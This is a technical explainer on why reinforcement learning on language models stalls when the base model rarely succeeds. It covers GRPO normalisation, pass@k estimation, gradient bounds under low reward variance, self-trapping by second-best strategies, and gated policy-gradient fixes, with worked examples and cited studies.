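# Why reinforcement learning on a weak base model can stall

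## What does reinforcement learning do to a language model, and what counts as a stall?

A large language model responds to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The model acquires those probabilities mostly in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check an answer.

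Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model has produced, so the result depends heavily on the base model. This is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, usually straight after pre-training. If the base model rarely or never finds an approach that works, training can run for hundreds of steps without improving it. A stall is a long stretch of training in which the success rate on the target task hardly changes. Some stalled runs later reach a point where they start to improve quickly, called the take-off, while others never do.

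### One training step on one puzzle

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle that makes a convenient first test for a training setup. The player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, the prompt might ask for 94 using 4, 6 and 25 once each, and one answer is 4 × 25 − 6. The policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to this prompt. Let p be the probability that a response sampled from π is correct, and let the initial success rate p0 be the value of p for the base model.

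*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, divides a training step into six stages. The trainer picks a batch of prompts. The model being trained (the policy) generates several complete responses (rollouts) for each prompt. A reward function scores every rollout. The trainer turns the scores into advantages, computes a loss from them, and updates the model's parameters. The updated model generates the rollouts for the next step, so each update affects the data for later training.

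Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the puzzle, and two of them end in 4 × 25 − 6. The other six end in wrong expressions such as 4 × 25 + 6, which is 106. The checker gives the two correct rollouts a 1 and the rest a 0. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A rollout that reaches 100 and then adds 6 instead of subtracting it gets the same 0 as gibberish. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, so it could give credit for the 100, but it needs something that can judge a half-finished solution.

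A policy gradient method turns these scores into a change of parameters. In its basic form the update follows

∇J = E[(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y a response drawn from the policy, r its reward and J the average reward that training tries to raise. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The baseline b is a reference score, and the difference r − b is the advantage: how much better the response did than the baseline. Responses above the baseline become more likely and responses below it less so. The E stands for an average over the policy's own responses, and most of the trouble with stalls starts there.

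Methods differ in where they get the baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt. For rollout i in a group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. In the example μ is 2/8 = 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the clumsy passages of a winning rollout go up along with the decisive ones.

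The division by σ is optional, and contested. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop it, because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts agree. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, would give the eight rollouts advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the division does to the whole update. If k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update for that prompt points from the average wrong rollout towards the average correct one, with a multiplier of exactly

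σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Without the division the multiplier is σ². For a group of eight the numbers come out like this:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO advantage (correct / wrong) | Advantage without division (correct / wrong) | GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 |
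| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 |

The top and bottom rows matter most for stalls. When all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The prompt also contributes nothing when all eight succeed. A group is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which is about 66 percent for p = 0.05 and G = 8. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

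This also happens outside GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of its responses vary little, whatever the average reward. Optimizers that rescale the overall gradient do not solve this, because such prompts still contribute a negligible share of the batch's gradient.

### Counting the chance of at least one success

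A group needs at least one success before it can push the policy towards the right answer, so the natural measure of a base model is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that any one response is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the model Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In a group of eight responses, at least one success is nearly certain on the first problem, but the chance is 77 percent on the second and 4 percent on the third. With a hundred responses, the chance on the third problem rises to 39 percent.

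In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The difference can be large. With one correct response in 200, this estimator puts pass@100 at 0.50, while the naive formula gives 0.39.

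Liu and colleagues used pass@8 on 500 questions from the MATH competition dataset to check whether six base models were ready for reinforcement learning, and judged that all six were. They reasoned that a model that cannot sample a single correct response gives the algorithm no reward signal. But an average over 500 questions is a loose check, because a model can have a respectable pass@8 overall and still fail all eight attempts on many of the individual problems.

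### Imitation can supply what sampling cannot

Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to train a model after pre-training, makes the model more likely to produce solutions written by a person or a stronger model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares its gradient with the reinforcement learning gradient. They look almost the same because both contain ∇ log π(y | x), but supervised fine-tuning averages over these solutions, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own responses.

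Suppose the base model gives the right solution a probability of one in a million. Supervised fine-tuning starts raising that probability on the first step, while a reinforcement learning run with groups of eight would need 125,000 groups, on average, to sample the solution once. *GFT* (2026) explains the difference by rewriting supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning in which only the expert's exact response earns a reward and each update is multiplied by 1/π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing that response. The multiplier exactly offsets how rarely the response would be sampled. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such multiplier, so a response contributes in proportion to how often the model already produces it.

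Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses can teach a base model reasoning patterns it lacked. But this requires access to those responses, and a model can score well at imitation without being able to do the task. During supervised fine-tuning, it predicts each token from the expert's previous tokens. Verma warns that the loss can fall while the model still writes garbage when it has to continue from its own tokens.

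### Weak at what?

Whether a base model is weak depends on the task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths on star-shaped graphs. Several branches lead out from the centre of each graph, and the model must name the path to a given end point. With three branches of three nodes each, the model began with a success rate of about 20 percent and learned to solve the task under all four training methods they tried. With ten branches of ten nodes each, it never received a reward under any of the four methods.

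Even the wording around a question can determine whether a model answers it correctly. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on five benchmarks. With the same parameters, it averaged 38.2 percent when given only the question and 0.0 percent when they wrapped the question in the prompt template from another model, DeepSeek-R1.

A model can be weak even when it has the knowledge it needs. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on nine million text games to control exactly what the models saw. In one game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by bad luck. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. For a lock that rarely changes, the better bet after two failures is the hammer. The models were already familiar with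 the hammer as the normal tool for a different obstacle. The researchers varied how often the training games showed the switch from key to hammer at the right moment, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. A model at the rare end can take both actions but almost never combines them. Similarly, a Countdown player could multiply and subtract reliably but be very unlikely to try a product that overshoots the target.

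### Four reasons for a flat curve

A flat success rate can have at least four causes. They need different fixes, and the fix for one can waste computing time when the cause is another.

Sometimes no rollout succeeds. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, because the task was far beyond the base model and all the rollouts in each group got the same reward. Prakash and Buvanesh explain that zero rewards give zero gradients, so the parameters don't change. Training for longer doesn't help in this case, and the model needs easier problems to start from or solutions from elsewhere. But the cause may be a bug, which is worth ruling out first. Verma's first attempt at Countdown also looked hopeless, because a 256-token limit cut off every rollout before it finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

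In other runs, successes occur but are too rare to move the model. When the switch to the hammer appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it within the standard budget of 102,400 attempts. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the 1-in-232 case four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. More sampling can therefore be enough when p0 is small, though the wait grows steeply as p0 falls, and no amount of sampling helps when p0 is zero. It is hard to tell from a log whether p0 is small or zero. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, a thousand rollouts will contain no success 37 percent of the time. Verma nearly stopped a run of a 32-billion-parameter model because 70 percent of its steps showed zero reward, although the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

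The curve can also flatten because a worse strategy absorbs the probability. In this case rewards are plentiful. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse a stripped-down setting with a fixed list of options, in which each option has a score and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Under the policy gradient, the score of option a changes at the rate

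π(a) · A(a)

which is its probability times its advantage. Take three of their options, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent. The average reward is 0.149, so the best option has the largest advantage, 0.851. Its score nevertheless rises at a rate of only 0.0085, against 0.0376 for the second-best option, which the policy tries five times as often. The second-best option pulls ahead. Something similar happened in the chest game: in the runs that failed to learn the switch, the key kept earning rewards, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the little probability that the hammer had. Extra steps of the same training can make this worse for a long while, so the remedy has to protect the rarer option or change how the update weighs it.

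Finally, reward may level off after an early gain because the model has learned all it can from the current problems. Verma's runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, climbed quickly and settled at 94 to 95 percent. That is a success, and the only change needed is harder problems. Researchers disagree about whether such a plateau marks the limit of the base model; Yue and colleagues think it usually does. Mixed training sets make the pattern harder to spot. Prakash and Buvanesh trained on equal parts of the impossible ten-branch graphs and easy graphs with two branches, and the average reward rose to about 0.5 and stuck. The model had learned to explore two branches and then answer, which works on the easy half and fails on the hard half, but an average of 0.5 could be mistaken for partial progress on both. Verma advises logging the share of all-correct groups and the share of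 all-wrong groups separately, because the average reward doesn't show whether the problems should get harder or easier.

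## Why does a model that rarely succeeds learn so slowly?

Since unanimous groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update, a prompt with success rate p counts only when its group of G rollouts is mixed, with both successes and failures. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With groups of 16, 81 percent of groups contribute to the update when the success rate p is 0.1, 15 percent when it is 0.01, and 1.6 percent when it is 0.001. At p = 0.001, the policy has to generate about a thousand responses to the prompt, on average, for each group that contributes.

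A shortage of mixed groups is only part of the problem. Even with unlimited rollouts, a policy gradient improves the model slowly when p is small, and a policy with a single parameter is enough to show why.

### One prompt and two responses

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, a correct one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. The policy has a single score z, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability of the correct response:

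p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 means p = 0.5, and a score of −6.9 means p = 0.001. The average reward J equals p. Suppose also that training follows the exact gradient, as if every group were infinitely large, and takes very small steps. Time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p). The policy gradient moves z at a rate equal to the slope of J, so dz/dt = p(1 − p) as well. Multiplying the two gives

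dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p appears because the policy rarely produces the correct response, so that response has little weight in the average. The other comes from the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at low probabilities. Raising z by 0.1 increases p from 0.5 to 0.525, but only from 0.001 to 0.0011.

Integrating from p0 to 0.5 gives the learning time:

T = 1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)

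The learning time is about 13 units from p0 = 0.1, 108 from 0.01 and 1,013 from 0.001. For small p0 the first term dominates, so the time is roughly 1/p0.

Most of that time goes to gains too small to notice. The policy takes half the total time to go from 0.001 to 0.002, and 89 percent of it to reach 0.01. The climb from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only the last 13 of the 1,013 units. A plot of the success rate would show a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, even though nothing about the training changed.

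Real models choose among many responses, but learning speed still depends on the starting probability. In Mei and Osband's three-option example, each score changed in proportion to the option's probability. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, found the same factor in the expected change of a token's score under group-based methods such as GRPO. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients and any finite number of options, the gap to the best achievable reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The constant multiplying 1/t depends on the starting probabilities, and experiments in the same paper confirm that no sharper analysis could remove this dependence. If all K options start equally likely, the probability of the best one never falls below 1/K, but a pre-trained language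 model starts with far less even probabilities.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

In a very large group, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is √(p(1 − p)), so the score moves at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

and the learning time becomes

T = 2(1 − 2p0) / √(p0(1 − p0))

or about 2/√p0 when p0 is small. From p0 = 0.001 that is 63 units. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes the same change as a change of objective: with the division, training maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. This function is steep near zero, and a tiny gain at p = 0.001 counts about 16 times as much as an equal gain at p = 0.5.

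The improvement from 1/p0 to 1/√p0 depends on the group being large, however. When G is much smaller than 1/p, nearly every mixed group has exactly one success. Such a group turns up with probability of about G·p and moves z by √(G − 1)/G, so the average push is about

p · √(G − 1)

This is proportional to p, as it was without the division. The push is about √G times as large, but the learning time still grows like 1/p0. Integrating the exact average for groups of 16 gives the third column of times below.

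| p0 | No division, exact gradient | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 268 |

The growth down each column is more informative than the differences along a row, because the division enlarges the steps at every p and a higher learning rate could have some of the same effect. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the learning time by 9.4 without the division, by 3.2 with it in very large groups, and by 8.2 with it in groups of 16.

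Bay and Yearick calculated how large a group must be for the division to have nearly its full large-group effect. A prompt with a success rate of 50 percent needs 11 rollouts to get 95 percent of the large-group gradient, whereas a prompt with a success rate of 5 percent needs 69. With the common group size of eight, the harder prompt gets only about half of that gradient. They also trained 6,000 simulated prompts of this one-score kind in groups of eight, with starting difficulties taken from the Big-Math problems. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. The division therefore speeds up learning on hard prompts even in small groups, but only by a fixed factor.

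Tests on real models gave similar results. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with groups of eight answers. For the first hundred steps, runs that divided by the standard deviation were indistinguishable from runs that didn't. In many groups during those steps, all eight answers were right or all were wrong. The prompts that did produce a gradient had similar success rates, so dividing by their standard deviations scaled them all alike. By step 300, the runs with the division were ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter version on problems it could already mostly solve, the division made no clear difference.

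A more drastic correction, the natural policy gradient, would remove almost all of the learning time's dependence on p0 in the one-score policy. It rescales each update according to how much that update changes the output probabilities. This would make z rise at a constant rate, so the learning time from p0 = 0.001 would be ln(999), or about 6.9 units. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the method is impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

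Even then, the trainer would have to find successes to learn from. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses training rules under which the success rate grows as p(1 − p) times the weight the trainer gives the prompt. With a constant weight, this is the same fast growth. The paper then counts rollouts instead of optimisation time. At a low success rate, it takes about 1/p rollouts to get one success, and counting 1/p rollouts for each unit of time brings the 6.9 units back up to about 1,005.

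### The gradient bound for real language models

A language model has billions of parameters and writes responses hundreds of tokens long, so the two-response derivation does not carry over directly. The result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that little variation in reward means little gradient does apply, and Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved it as an explicit bound. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

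‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

V(x) is the average reward on the prompt, L is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses. The factor γ measures how sensitive the model's token scores can be to changes in its parameters. It varies by model and prompt but does not depend on the reward.

The proof splits the responses by whether their reward is within some distance c of the average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the responses outside this range to STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4LγSTD²/c² to the gradient. The remaining responses all earn nearly the same reward. The softmax can make one of them more likely only by making others less likely, and shifting probability between responses with nearly equal rewards barely changes the average reward, so they contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting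 c = STD^(2/3) and adding the two limits gives the theorem.

The bound does not include the average reward, so a prompt whose likely responses all earn 0.3 gets as little gradient as one whose likely responses all earn 0.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the bound is quite loose. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.001 reduces the bound by a factor of about six, but it reduces the exact gradient in the two-response case by a factor of 250. Ge and colleagues proved a tighter bound, in which the gradient is at most proportional to p(1 − p), but only for a simpler kind of policy and for prompts with a single correct response.

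Razin, Wang and colleagues showed that when the reward varies little, the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient. This keeps a gradient that starts small from growing quickly and speeding up learning. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward on any prompt is therefore at least of the order of v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts.

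### Why Adam does not help

Most language model training uses the optimizer Adam, which divides the update to each parameter by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This rescaling cannot raise one prompt's share of the batch's gradient. In the two-response setting, a prompt with p = 0.3 contributes 0.21 to the gradient and a prompt with p = 0.001 contributes 0.001. Adam rescales their sum, so both contributions change by the same factor and the ratio stays at 210 to 1. The easier prompt therefore largely determines the direction of the update. Raising the learning rate also leaves the ratio unchanged, and it can make training unstable.

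GRPO's division does act on each prompt separately, which is why it can change the ratio where Adam cannot.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and T5

In 2023, Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested their theorem on GPT-2 and a small version of T5, using GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Both models are now mostly of historical interest, and the rewards came from text-similarity measures or learned scorers rather than an answer checker, but the experiments still show what low reward variance looks like in practice.

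The researchers sampled ten responses per prompt from each base model. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation around it. Two of these were NarrativeQA, where the model answers a question about a passage, and ToTTo, where it describes a table in one sentence. The base model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its ten responses were about equally bad.

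Reinforcement learning changed the reward least on prompts where the reward initially varied little. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of the reward and the size of its later change was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB, a film-review dataset where most of the low-variance prompts already had a high reward, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Reinforcement learning also fell further behind supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more low-variance prompts.

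Language models can write an enormous number of different responses, so reinforcement learning might have failed simply because it never sampled the good ones. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers built tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every answer. They used two image-classification datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs, each with its own small neural network.

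In the first phase of one experiment, researchers gave each example several random labels and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over them. In the second phase, only one label per example earned a reward of 1, and every other label earned −1. The rewarded label was one the network had already learned for some examples and a new one for the rest. When it was new, nearly all the answers the network was likely to give earned the same −1. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients quickly solved the examples with learned labels, but could not reach a high reward on those with new labels in a reasonable time. Supervised fine-tuning quickly solved both. Because exact gradients account for every possible label instead of a random sample, insufficient exploration cannot explain the difference.

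The accompanying theory, for a linear classifier, shows that if the network starts out with the wrong answer, reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/STD² to correct it, while supervised fine-tuning needs at most order ln(1/STD). The one-prompt policy behaves the same way. Under supervised fine-tuning, its score rises at the rate 1 − p, which stays close to 1 when p is small, and going from p0 = 0.001 to 0.5 takes 7.9 units of time, compared with 1,013 under reinforcement learning.

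This suggested that a little imitation beforehand might be enough, because it only has to create some variation in reward for reinforcement learning to use. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all made the result worse. After a full round of supervised fine-tuning, it reached a final reward of 0.54. When the researchers cut that round to 1 percent of the labelled inputs and 40 percent of the training steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96 percent of that reward. This may not fully carry over to current practice, because these tasks mostly required the model to recognise what kind of output to give.

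### Tests on later models

Razin, Wang and colleagues then manipulated the reward variance directly. They trained the language model Pythia-2.8B to write better responses to general requests, using another model's scores in place of human judgement. In one condition, they moved the scores closer together without changing how the responses ranked. This reward was perfectly accurate about which of two responses was better, but the policy improved more slowly than it did with less accurate rewards that separated the responses more clearly. Across the few rewards they compared, the initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in training reward during the first pass through the data.

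The most direct test with right-or-wrong rewards on a current model is *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps, using GRPO's advantages. In a run with four answers per group, 55 percent of the 800 logged groups were all wrong and 14 percent were all correct, so 69 percent contributed no gradient. If the model had a 25 percent chance of solving every problem, which is close to its initial accuracy, only 32 percent of groups would have been all wrong or all correct. The real problems were a mixture of very hard and very easy ones, and any such mixture produces more of these groups than a set of problems that all have the same average success rate.

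Over seven repeats, training with groups of four raised accuracy from 25.5 percent to only 28.4 percent, while groups of eight raised it to 81.7 percent. This difference is much larger than we would expect from the number of mixed groups alone. For a problem with a 5 percent success rate, going from four rollouts to eight raises the chance of a mixed group from 19 to 34 percent. A plausible explanation is that learning speeds up as the success rate rises, so a moderately faster run can begin improving rapidly within 200 steps while a slower one is still making little progress.

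The comparison does not hold compute fixed, because groups of eight use twice as many rollouts per prompt. The starting point of 25.5 percent is also surprisingly low for a 9-billion-parameter model of this generation on grade-school problems, so part of what the model learned may have been how to present an answer that the checker would accept.

### Help from other prompts

The one-prompt policy leaves out something that matters in every real run, which is that all the prompts share the same parameters. An update that makes the model better at one problem can also raise p on another problem that has never produced a success. With a score zᵢ for each prompt i, the exact policy gradient becomes, up to a constant,

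dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where Kᵢⱼ measures how far a parameter change that raises the score of prompt j also raises the score of prompt i. Take Kᵢᵢ = 1 and a hard prompt with p = 0.001, whose own successes push its score up at a rate of 0.001. A second prompt with p = 0.5 and an overlap of just 0.01 adds 0.0025, more than twice as much. The learning time of 1/p0 is therefore not a law for problems in a mixed training set.

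This help fades as the second prompt's success rate approaches 100 percent, because pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) goes to zero, so a hard prompt needs a supply of neighbours that the model is still learning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) points to recent methods that keep training focused on problems of intermediate difficulty, where the policy both succeeds and fails. The overlap can also be negative, so that progress on one problem lowers p on another. Ge and colleagues compared the gradients of pairs of GSM8K problems and found almost no overlap at the start of training and considerably more by the end. If that holds generally, hard prompts get little help from their neighbours early in training, when they need it most.

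Experiments on mixed sets of mathematics problems suggest that learning from easier problems often helps too little with hard ones. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and most such problems continued to produce no gradient throughout training, even though the model was learning from the others. The model may have had a small chance of solving some of the problems it always failed, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved results on the easy subsets of problems but did little or nothing for the hard ones, even when training concentrated on them. Prolonged training did give the models some new abilities on hard problems, but it made them worse at easier ones.

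## How can a worse strategy that sometimes works hold training back?

The policy in the previous section had only one way to earn a reward, so following the exact gradient could only make that response more likely. Most problems allow several strategies, and a mediocre one can succeed often enough to displace a better one, as happened with the model that learned to explore two branches of a graph and then answer. Performance then improves quickly at first but levels off below what the best strategy would achieve.

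### Three options, one trap

Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. They illustrate it with the three-option problem from the first section, which originates in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Each option can represent a strategy, and its reward can represent how often that strategy succeeds. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses the options with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent, respectively.

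Each option's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the second-best option, which the policy tries more often than the best one, gains faster at first. With a step size of 0.4, ordinary policy gradient needs over 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best option, even though every update uses the exact gradient.

If we apply the update rule step by step, the worst option loses most of its probability in the first hundred or so updates, while the second-best climbs to about 96 percent and the average reward rises from 0.15 to about 0.88. The best option triples to about 3 percent in that time, but then falls to a low of about 0.4 percent after roughly 2,000 updates, when the second-best has more than 99 percent. Most of the remaining updates only restore the probability that the best option lost. The average reward stays close to 0.9 for thousands of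 updates before it climbs to 1.0.

A small change in the starting point avoids the stall. If the best option starts with a probability of 5 percent and the second-best with 1 percent, the policy is already close to the optimum after 100 updates. The average reward at the start is 0.153 in this case and 0.149 in the case that stalls, so measuring the base model's success rate would barely distinguish them.

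### Why useless options help the second-best

If only the two good options existed, the average reward would lie between 0.9 and 1.0, so the second-best option would have a negative advantage from the first update. Starting from the same ratio of one to five, the best option would become as likely as the second-best after about 100 updates. The worst option pulls the average below 0.9, which gives the second-best option a positive advantage.

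Once the second-best option has nearly all the probability, its advantage is approximately

0.8 · π(worst) − 0.1 · π(best)

and, because its probability is close to 1, its score rises at about the same rate. The best option's score rises at about 0.1 · π(best). The best option therefore gains on the second-best only when it is at least four times as likely as the worst. That takes a long time, because a rare bad option fades as slowly as a rare good option grows.

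In general, the required ratio is

(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. Raising the second-best reward from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 4 to about 45. A strategy that is almost as good as the best one is therefore harder to leave than a clearly inferior one, although staying with it also costs less.

The trap in this example depends on an unlucky start, but Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, shows that random sampling can lead to a similar position even when all options start equally likely. He considers two good options whose average rewards differ by a small gap Δ, along with a number of much worse ones. The policy learns from noisy sampled rewards instead of exact averages. As the bad options lose probability, the two good ones gain it before there are enough samples to distinguish them.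 Unless the learning rate is very small, the policy ends up with nearly all its probability on one of the two, more or less at random. If that is the worse one, training continues from a very unfavourable position.

Avoiding this can require a learning rate on the order of Δ², whereas a rate just below Δ is enough when there are only two options. If the gap Δ is 0.1, those rates are about 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Lattimore's proof covers a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient, and the number of bad options it requires grows with the logarithm of the training time. He believes three options would be too few.

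### Chains of decisions can take exponentially long

The wait can be far longer when the value of one decision depends on later ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem in which the policy moves through a chain of states and has at most three actions in each. All actions start out equally likely, and training uses exact gradients, so neither a bad start nor sampling noise can be to blame. They prove that coming reasonably close to the best achievable reward takes at least on the order of

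(1/η) · N^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

updates. N is the number of states, η the step size and c a positive constant. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many decisions ahead matter. The exponent itself grows exponentially with that number.

Most of the important states in the chain offer a safe exit worth about 0.5. They also offer an action that moves onward, worth about 1 if the policy makes the right choices in the states that follow. A third action usually exits but has a small chance of moving onward. At first the policy chooses badly in later states, so moving onward is worth less than exiting, and the gradient correctly makes the onward action less likely. This continues until the policy has nearly mastered the state two places ahead. By then the onward action is so rare that recovering it takes a very long time.

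Li and colleagues show that the time needed to learn each state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if an early state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places after it take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This is a worst case, with rewards and connections chosen to produce it. The theorem shows that exact gradients alone do not guarantee that plain policy gradient will escape in a reasonable time, but it does not imply that language models face such long waits on mathematics problems. The natural policy gradient, described in the previous section as impractical for language models, avoids this problem because the number of updates it needs does not grow with the number of states.

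### Removing the push from failures

Mei and Osband study a change to the update that targets self-trapping directly. They define an option's surprisal as −log π(a), which is large for options that the policy rarely picks, and its delight as its advantage times its surprisal. Their method, Delightful Policy Gradient, multiplies each option's term in the gradient by a gate

w(a) = sigmoid(delight(a) / τ)

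where τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the gate separates good from bad. An option that the policy picks almost every time gets a weight of about one half. Rare options with a positive advantage get more than that, and rare options with a clearly negative advantage get almost nothing.

The gate works by reducing a side effect of failures. When an option fails, ordinary policy gradient lowers its score and raises each other option's score in proportion to that other option's probability. Suppose the policy is near the lowest point of the run above, with 0.4 percent on the best option, 99.5 percent on the second-best and 0.1 percent on the worst. A failure of the worst option then raises the second-best's score about 250 times as much as the best's. With the updates from all three options combined, both scores rise at a rate of 0.0004, so the best option does not gain on the second-best.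 At a temperature of 1, the gate gives the worst option a weight of 0.004. The best option's score then rises at a rate of 0.00025, and the second-best's falls at the same rate.

For a version that discards every option with a negative advantage, Mei and Osband prove an upper limit on the time to escape:

time ≤ (4K / (Δ · ε)) · log(π(trap) / π(best))

K is the number of options, Δ is how much more reward the best option gives than the trap, and ε is the starting probability of everything outside the trap. The theorem applies when the policy is close to the trap and the best option has at least 1/K of the probability outside it. The time in the theorem runs until the best option becomes as likely as the trap or the policy leaves the region near the trap.

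They call the limit logarithmic because it depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio. But ε also shrinks as the best option becomes rarer, so the limit grows at least as fast as 1/π(best). With only two options, the actual escape time grows that way too. The gate therefore removes the trap, but not the slow learning at low probabilities described in the previous section.

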